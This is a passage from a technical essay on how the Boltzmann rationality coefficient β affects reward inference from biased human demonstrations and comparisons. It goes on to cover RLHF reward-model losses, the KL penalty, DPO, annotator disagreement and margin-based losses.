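Real people may not follow the Boltzmann formula at any β. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with several biases by distorting how they calculate the value of each state, then applying the formula at β = 1 to the distorted values. Myopic simulated people gave too little weight to future rewards. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimated it. Those with an "extremal" bias gave too much weight to the most intense moment of a trajectory.

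Fitting β reduced regret when the demonstrations came from myopic or extremal people, but regret often remained well above that of a robot with the correct model of the bias. For people with both biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the gap between the last two could easily be due to chance. In a separate test with myopic people, assuming β = 0.5 brought the default closer to the other methods, and β = 5 made it worse. This suggests that fitting β helps partly because it makes the robot trust biased demonstrations less.

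Fitting β on a calibration task didn't help when the person was optimistic, because the β that best described an optimist varied from one reward function to another. For the strongest optimism and pessimism, the Boltzmann formula didn't fit the person's behaviour well under any reward function.

A good fit wasn't enough to identify the reward either. The formula could describe extremely myopic people closely, and their fitted β hardly varied. But nearly all the candidate rewards explained their behaviour equally well, because someone who looks only one square ahead gives little sign of what she wants further away.

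*Human irrationality* reports worse results from assuming the Boltzmann model. Its simulations used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The robot assumed β = 10 whatever the person's bias was. The simulations measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the robot gave to the true reward. For some biases, the Boltzmann robot scored worse than a robot that ignored the person's behavior, which would score ln 64, or 4.16.

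In one of the paper's examples, a myopic person in a gridworld walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The robot assumes she considered both and concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

The robot often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it assumed the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two kinds of myopia, discounting the future too steeply and planning only a fixed number of steps ahead.

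These results may not conflict with the benefits that Ghosal and colleagues found, because the two studies tested different things. The Boltzmann robot in *Human irrationality* used a fixed and fairly high β, so some of its errors may have come from overconfidence rather than the wrong type of model. Confident errors also increase log loss very heavily, but they increase regret only if they change the robot's behaviour. A robot with a fitted β might therefore behave tolerably and still be wrong about what the person wants.

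Treating a biased person as noisy can also waste information. *Human irrationality* simulated drivers with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged between two other cars. With the correct model of their planning, the robot typically gave the true reward a probability of 0.50 for the short-sighted drivers and 0.25 for the others, which is no better than guessing.

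Consistent habits cause a different problem. In an example from *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, a person takes route A to work four days running, although route B is better. If the reward is known, the Boltzmann formula still predicts route B with high probability on the fifth day, because it treats each day as a separate decision. If the reward is unknown, the robot treats four days of one habit as four independent pieces of evidence. When it is comparing two hypotheses that reverse the rewards of the two routes, this has the same effect as assuming a β four times too high.

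### Choosing what to ask

A robot that chooses its own questions needs β to predict which answers will be useful. Suppose someone has a favourite among eight cafés in a town with 92 other places to go. Her favourite is worth 1 point and everywhere else is worth 0. The robot can watch her choose one of the 100 places, or ask her to choose between two of the cafés. The table shows how many bits of information about her favourite it can expect to gain from each.

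| β | Watching her choose a place | Comparing two cafés |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.24 |

At β = 1, she will probably go somewhere that reveals almost nothing about her favourite café, so the comparison is more useful. At β = 5, she usually goes straight to her favourite, which the comparison is unlikely to include. A robot that assumed the wrong β could therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues found the same pattern in their gridworld, where comparisons were more informative for unreliable people and demonstrations for reliable ones, even when a person's β was the same for both. They argue that this undermines the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons.

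They then simulated people with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot. To find out where an error in β did the most damage, they gave the robot either the correct values or the default of 1 for choosing questions, and separately for interpreting the answers. Using the correct values to choose questions made a large difference because the robot then asked for comparisons. After that, assuming β = 1 when interpreting the answers only made the robot underestimate how reliable they were.

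The second stage mattered more when the robot assumed β = 10 for all three types of feedback and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stopping. The robot still asked mostly for demonstrations, the most reliable type, but treated them as more reliable than they were.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which the screen displayed as points for each colour. The demonstrations were deliberately hard, because the game ran at six steps per second and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if the player didn't press a key in time. The comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how long each trajectory spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four reward functions and tested the robot on the fifth.

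Compared with assuming β = 1, fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for a robot that chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no clear difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because they treat 35 trials by seven people as independent. The study's design also favoured fitting β, because it made one task hard and the other easy. The results show that a separate β for each kind of feedback can help when reliability differs this much, but not how often such differences occur in practice.

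### Can a small error in the model cause a large error in the reward?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies errors of any kind in the assumed model, including a wrong β. It measures the error in the model by the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and learned reward parameters.

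Their first theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any data set, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose true reward differs from the learned one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. Each observed action is also the one this person was most likely to take.

The construction gives the person a strange habit. Suppose a cyclist once steered at exactly 12.37 degrees, which under the assumed model suggests that she likes quiet. She might instead like speed and be strongly attracted to angles very close to 12.37 degrees. If that range of angles is narrow enough, the habit hardly affects her overall behaviour, but it completely changes what that one observation suggests about her preferences.

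Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, because her habits would have to match the recorded data. Her probability curve peaks at 12.37 degrees, but so narrowly that she would rarely steer there, and a new record of her rides would probably miss it. The theorem also doesn't imply that a small error in β is dangerous, because changing β raises or lowers the probabilities of good actions in general, not just the recorded ones.

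The second theorem rules out such habits by assuming strong log-concavity. Under this assumption, the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. An action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises then can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. The expected error in the reward satisfies

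$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the learned one, π* gives the person's real choice probabilities and π̃ gives the assumed ones, both under the true reward. Halving the model's error therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

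The published proof has a gap because it drops a term as if it were a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The term is actually an average over choices made under a different reward, so it can be negative. A shorter argument shows that the bound still holds with unlimited data.

1. The learned reward makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the assumed model. Because of the curvature, the true reward must have a lower average log-probability, by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two.
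2. No model can give the observed choices a higher average log-probability than the person's real choice probabilities do.
3. The gap in step 1 is therefore no larger than the gap between the real probabilities and the assumed model under the true reward. This second gap is the KL divergence in the bound.

We can apply the bound to a wrong β. Suppose one minute less traffic is worth 1 point to a cyclist. The app restricts the weight to between 0 and 1 and has her choose between routes that differ by one minute of traffic. If her β is 1 but the app assumes 2, it learns a weight of 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. The KL divergence is 0.083 and c is 0.42, so the bound on the squared error is 0.39. If traffic is the only feature, this error does no harm, because the app still recommends the route with the least traffic.

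The bound becomes much weaker when the formula predicts nearly perfect choices, because the curve flattens there. If the weight could be as high as 3, 2/c would rise from 44 at an assumed β of 1 to about 1,800 at an assumed β of 3.

Strong log-concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. In a three-by-three grid example from Hong and colleagues, moving up from the centre is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing someone move up therefore supports two separate ranges of the parameter, and a small error in the model could move the estimate from one range to the other.

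They also derive bounds for two biases, false beliefs about how the world works and myopia. For both, the KL divergence is at most a constant times the size of the bias, but the constants are too large for the bounds to guarantee much. In their gridworlds, which had five actions, a goal worth 3 points and future rewards discounted by 2% per step, the constant for false beliefs is at least 75,000.

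The errors in the experiments were far smaller. In three gridworlds, a robot had to learn the value of a distant goal from people who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In a version of the game Lunar Lander, it had to work out where simulated players were trying to land when they misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning the game. In all these tests, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

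Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to compensate too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then mixed the imitation program with a near-optimal player in different proportions and used each mixture as the robot's model of the human. The more the model resembled the imitation program, the more accurately the robot inferred the landing site. This is encouraging, but adding more of the imitation program guarantees that the model moves closer to how the players behaved, and real attempts to improve a model may not. None of these experiments varied β itself.

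### How fast does the loss grow with the error in β?

If a person's coefficient is β and the algorithm assumes β̂, her behaviour looks like that of someone with coefficient β̂ whose rewards are β/β̂ times as large. Villin and colleagues (2026) show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to (β/β̂ − 1)². More demonstrations can't remove this loss, because they only make the algorithm more certain of the rescaled reward.

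A rescaled reward causes a loss here only because the algorithm maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus, as in the effort model, so the reward's scale affects how randomly it should behave. For example, two options might be worth 1 and 0, with an assumed β of 1. If the person's β is actually 1.1, the algorithm learns a gap of 1.1 and picks the better option 75.0% of the time instead of the ideal 73.1%, which loses 0.00095 points of reward plus entropy. If the person's β is 1.2, the loss is 0.0037, about four times as large. An algorithm that maximized reward alone would choose the better option every time and lose nothing in either case.

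The bound holds only for small errors in β. If a task has ten steps, the assumed β is 1, the feature and weight vectors have length 1, and the demonstrations can reveal every weight, Villin and colleagues' condition allows β to be wrong by only about 0.9%. Most estimates of β from human choices are much less precise. Even the calibration example with 100 answers had a standard error of about 23%.

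## What does the model do in training language models from human comparisons?

The standard method for training a chatbot from comparisons leaves β out. An annotator reads a prompt x and two answers, and picks one. The developer then fits a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its representation of the text into a single score. If s(x, y) is the score of answer y, and the annotator chose y_c over y_r, the loss for that comparison is

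$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator picks y_c with probability σ(β × the difference in reward). Setting β to 1 and taking the negative logarithm of this probability gives this loss, so lowering the loss makes the recorded choices more probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward. The annotators' β needn't be 1, because the scores s estimate βr rather than r alone.

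Each prompt's scores also include an arbitrary constant. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no choice probability, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, so a poem with a score of 3 isn't necessarily better than a recipe with a score of 2. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposes asking people to compare answers to different prompts, which would fix these constants relative to one another. It shows that under certain assumptions such answers differ more in reward on average than answers to the same prompt, so annotators with a given β would label more pairs correctly. But β might be lower for such unusual comparisons.

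### How much can one comparison teach?

Statisticians designed the Bradley-Terry model for repeated comparisons of the same items. Sun and colleagues cite a public ranking of 130 chatbots based on more than 1.7 million comparisons, where each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward-model training, an answer typically appears in only one comparison. If each answer's score could vary freely, the best-fitting gap between the two scores would be infinite.

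The gaps are finite in practice because the network can't set each score separately, and because developers stop training early. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they most often go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. Sun and colleagues prove that if the reward is a smooth enough function of the features the network receives, the network's scores approach the true reward, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. Their bound on the error is looser for pairs with very large gaps.

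*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) explains why pairs with a large reward gap provide little information. If p is the probability that the annotator picks the first answer, the information in the comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 38 times larger at a gap of 0 than at a gap of 5. The information also grows with the square of the difference in the answers' features, so comparing near-identical answers provides little as well. The most informative pairs have moderate gaps, as in calibration.

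### The chance of a random answer

Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers often cite the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues as a founding paper of RLHF. With its 10% chance of a random answer, the probability of the recorded choice becomes

$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(s_c - s_r) + 0.05$$

where s_c and s_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected options. However far apart the scores are, this probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95. The table shows how strongly one comparison pulls the two scores apart, measured by how fast the loss falls as the gap s_c − s_r increases.

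| Score gap | Pull, standard loss | Pull with random answers |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.107 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.606 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

A negative gap means the reward model disagrees with the annotator. Under the standard loss, a comparison has more effect on training when the disagreement is larger. The extra term reverses this for large disagreements, because an accidental click then becomes the more likely explanation. The drawback is that the reward model also learns less from correct labels when it is confidently wrong.

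The term for random answers has not become part of the standard loss. Lambert wrote in September 2026 that developers do most preference tuning with Bradley-Terry models, and the loss he gives omits the term. He adds that many popular projects have modified the loss, but no single modification has become best practice. Comparisons are also now only one part of training. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can reward correct answers directly, without a model of human choice.

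### Annotator noise and the KL penalty

The developer next trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, while penalizing it for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage. If π(y | x) is the probability that the language model gives answer y, the training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[s(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

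This is the effort model again, with the reference model as the default and the KL coefficient λ as the price of leaving it. The solution therefore has the same form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(s(x,y)/\lambda\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add to one. If the annotators follow the Boltzmann formula with coefficient β, and the reward model has learned from them perfectly, then s is βr plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels with Z(x), which leaves

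$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The trained model depends on β and λ only through their ratio, β/λ. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and one is better by 1 point. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the trained model produces the better answer at odds of 7.4 to 1. If the annotators were half as reliable (β = 0.5), the odds would fall to 2.7 to 1, and halving λ would restore them.

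Noisy annotators therefore have the same effect as a stronger penalty. This extra caution depends on how noisy each label is, not on how much the developer knows about the reward. Even if a million noisy labels determined the reward precisely, the trained model would still stay closer to the reference model than a developer who chose λ for the true reward had intended.

A developer can correct for β without knowing it by trying several values of λ and keeping the one that works best, but only if β is the same everywhere. Suppose annotators have a β of 2 for cooking questions and 0.5 for legal ones. At λ = 0.5, a one-point advantage gives odds of 55 to 1 for a cooking answer but only 2.7 to 1 for a legal one, and no single λ corrects both.

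Rescaling the scores can also break the link between β and λ. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) mention in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that developers normalize the reward model's output to keep training stable. If they divide the scores by their overall spread, they remove an overall β, and λ alone determines how far the model moves, but the differences between cooking and legal questions remain.

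### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the language model to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to express the reward in terms of the language model.

1. Take the logarithm of the solution and solve for the score, which gives s(x, y) = λ ln(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + λ ln Z(x).
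2. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula for two answers to the same prompt. Both scores contain λ ln Z(x), so it cancels. This is essential, because computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer.
3. Replace π* with the language model in training, π, and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice.

The resulting loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

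Papers on DPO write β where this formula has λ. Like the rationality coefficient, this β multiplies a difference inside a logistic function, but the difference is in log-probabilities rather than in reward. It comes from the penalty in the training objective and does not describe the annotators.

Suppose annotators prefer one answer 73% of the time, so the expression inside σ should equal 1. DPO then multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the preferred answer over the other by e², or about 7.4, when λ = 0.5, and by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, when λ = 0.1.

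The DPO formula implicitly sets the annotators' own coefficient to 1. If it is really β, a developer who wants the best trade-off between true reward and a penalty weighted by λ should multiply the log-probabilities by βλ. Using λ alone gives the same exp(βr/λ) factor as training with a separate reward model.

The penalty also protects less than it seems to. When every annotator prefers the same answer, or the data contain only one label for each pair, the best-fitting difference in log-probabilities is infinite at any λ. Sun and colleagues cite Azar and colleagues for this criticism of DPO.

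The same letter has other meanings in this literature, sometimes within one paper. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the inverse of the KL coefficient.

| Where β appears | What it means |
|---|---|
| Horter and colleagues, reward-model loss | Rationality coefficient |
| Horter and colleagues, settings for training the language model | λ, set to 0.04 |
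| Çağatan and Akgün, KL penalty and DPO | λ |
| Halpern and colleagues, KL penalty | 1/λ |

Çağatan and Akgün also tested training without a reference model by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. With this bonus, the ideal policy follows the plain Boltzmann formula over all possible answers. They trained models of three sizes to summarize online posts. With the entropy bonus, the middle-sized model never did better than before this training, while training with the KL penalty was stable and effective. The larger and smaller models sometimes trained stably with the bonus, but the smaller one improved about as much without it. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the difference between sizes may be due to chance.

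### Is a score gap noise or disagreement?

If annotators choose answer A over answer B three times out of four, the fitted reward gap is about 1.1, whether the minority answers are mistakes or reflect different tastes. Sun and colleagues describe disagreement between people as the canonical reading of the model. In this reading, each annotator's personal bias determines her answer, and the logistic curve describes how these biases vary across people.

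If all the variation is noise, a gap of 1.1 means that A is better for everyone. If the variation is disagreement, the gap measures how many people prefer A but not how much they care. The three-quarters who prefer A might barely notice the difference, while the remaining quarter find A offensive.

When people's preferences differ, giving each answer a single score also amounts to a voting rule, the Borda count, which dates from the 18th century and ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues show this for the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and freely adjustable scores. At the best fit, slightly changing one answer's score can't reduce the average loss, so the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank answers by their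 actual win rates.

Suppose a question has three answers, one blunt, one gentle and one rambling. 60% of annotators rank them in that order, and the other 40% rank gentle first, rambling second and blunt last. Each pair of answers appears equally often in the comparisons.

| Answer | Average win rate | Fitted score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.70 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Blunt | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
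| Rambling | 0.20 | −1.24 | 0 |

The gentle answer gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer the blunt one. The reward model predicts that people will choose gentle over blunt 58% of the time, but they do so 40% of the time. Without the rambling answer, which nobody ranks first, the blunt answer would score 0.41 higher than the gentle one.

Adding paraphrases of the rambling answer would increase the gentle answer's lead. This resembles the red-bus problem, and Halpern and colleagues consider it especially natural for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer.

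Whether a compromise answer should rank first is a question about fairness, and developers sometimes settle it unintentionally when they clean their data. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects replace the annotators' votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The scores then rank answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, so the blunt answer ranks first. If all annotators shared one reward function and followed the Boltzmann formula, fitting to the individual votes would produce the same ranking.

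DPO leaves out the reward model but still has these difficulties. Dong and colleagues prove that their result about preference cycles, which no single set of scores can fit, also applies to DPO.

### A separate β for each comparison

The language model that Horter and colleagues use to flag biased comparisons acts as a judge. It estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. In their main experiment, β is then

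$$\beta=\sigma\big(30\,(0.40-D)\big)$$

This is close to a switch. β is 0.998 when D is 0.2, 0.5 when D is 0.4, and 0.002 when D is 0.6.

The experiment used questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. The researchers generated the labels rather than collecting them from people. Each question had four labels, three for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model with seven billion parameters, and tested the result on 2,900 new questions.

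| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| β = 1 for every comparison | 1.8% |
| β set by the judge | 67.6% |

Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a value drawn at random for each question, did about as badly as 1. As in the Linda problem, a β shared by all the labels can't change which answer scores higher. When the two answers have equal scores, each label pulls on the scores with a strength of β/2, so the correct answer can end up with the higher score only if the β for the biased labels is less than a third of the β for the correct label.

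Horter and colleagues describe β as a weight that reduces the influence of doubtful comparisons. But the loss in their training settings is −ln σ(β(s_c − s_r)), where s_c and s_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, so β multiplies the score gap and not the loss. The gradient of this loss with respect to the score gap has magnitude βσ(−β(s_c − s_r)), so lowering β can increase a comparison's influence.

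| Score gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1, multiplying the gap | Weight of 0.1, multiplying the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.062 | 0.099 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.001 |

Once the reward gap in favor of the chosen response exceeds about 3.1, a comparison with β = 0.1 produces a larger gradient on that gap than one with β = 1. At β = 0.1, the annotator's choice is still fairly uncertain at a gap of 5, so widening the gap makes the choice noticeably more probable. If the choice was biased and the reward model has already learned the bias, lowering β to 0.1 would reinforce the mistake. A developer who only wants doubtful labels to count for less should instead multiply their loss by a weight below 1.

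The problem probably had little effect on these results. The formula gives most flagged comparisons a β far below 0.1, and when β is 0.002, the pull can't exceed 0.002 at any gap. The problem would matter more with a gentler formula that produced many intermediate values of β.

The method's benefit depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge recognized with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with β = 1. For the four it recognized with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by at most one point. The judge was also systematically wrong about some biases, so the researchers used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to identify those biases and reverse the judge's verdicts on them.

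Much of the improvement may therefore come from the judge's knowledge of the right answers. The researchers compared their method with fixed and random values of β, which contain none of this knowledge. A comparison with a reward model trained directly on the judge's verdicts would show whether the human labels and the β formula add anything to those verdicts.

They also added random errors to the judge's estimates until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and the recalculated β values still favoured correct labels on balance. They did not retrain the language model with these values, so the test doesn't show how many correct answers the retrained model would have given.

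### Margins

Some developers ask annotators how much better the chosen answer is. A higher β is a poor way to use this information, because it lets a smaller score gap explain the same choice, when a strong preference should produce a larger one. The developers of Meta's Llama 2 instead subtracted a margin m from the gap:

$$L=-\ln\sigma(s_c-s_r-m)$$

In Lambert's example, an annotator rates one answer 5 and the other 2, so the margin is 3. When the reward model's scores for the two answers also differ by 3, the gradient of the loss with respect to that score gap has magnitude 0.5, compared with 0.047 under the standard loss. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because its benefits diminished as they scaled up.

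With a margin m, the formula no longer gives the probability of a choice between two options. If the scores are equal and m is 1, each answer wins with probability 0.27, which leaves 0.46 unassigned. One could interpret the remainder as the chance that the annotator has no clear preference, but annotators who must choose an answer can't report that.

An adaptive margin can also come from the reward model itself. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models for chatbots that play fictional characters, where people find it hard to say which of two replies is better. The reward model keeps its ability to generate text, and m is set to the log-probability it gives the chosen reply minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. A positive margin increases the comparison's effect on training, while a negative margin, which occurs when the model gives the rejected reply the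 higher probability, reduces that effect, as though the label were doubtful.

Because these log-probabilities are sums over all the words in a reply, the margin also tends to be larger when the rejected reply is longer. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over the standard Bradley-Terry model at ranking replies. Their method also adds training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the margin alone.

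### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs accurate choice probabilities. If a developer generates 20 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, any scores that put the answers in the right order select the same one. Sun and colleagues therefore replace the Boltzmann formula with a weaker assumption, that annotators are right at least half the time and more often when the gap in reward is larger. Thurstone's normal curve also meets this condition.

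Sun and colleagues' alternative splits each comparison into two examples, with one answer labelled a winner and the other a loser. A standard classifier learns to predict which answers win, and the log odds of winning serve as the score. They compared the two approaches in over 12,000 training runs and describe the classifier as more flexible.

The classifier resolves disagreements between annotators in the same way. It estimates how often an answer beats a random opponent, which is again the Borda count. In the earlier example, it would score the gentle answer 0.85, the blunt one 0.41 and the rambling one −1.39, which puts them in the same order as before.

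Scoring answers in the right order is also not enough for training with a KL penalty, because the solution depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability and λ is 1. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the trained model gives the best answer 67% of the time. With scores of 0, 1 and 10, which are in the same order, it gives that answer more than 99.9% of the time.
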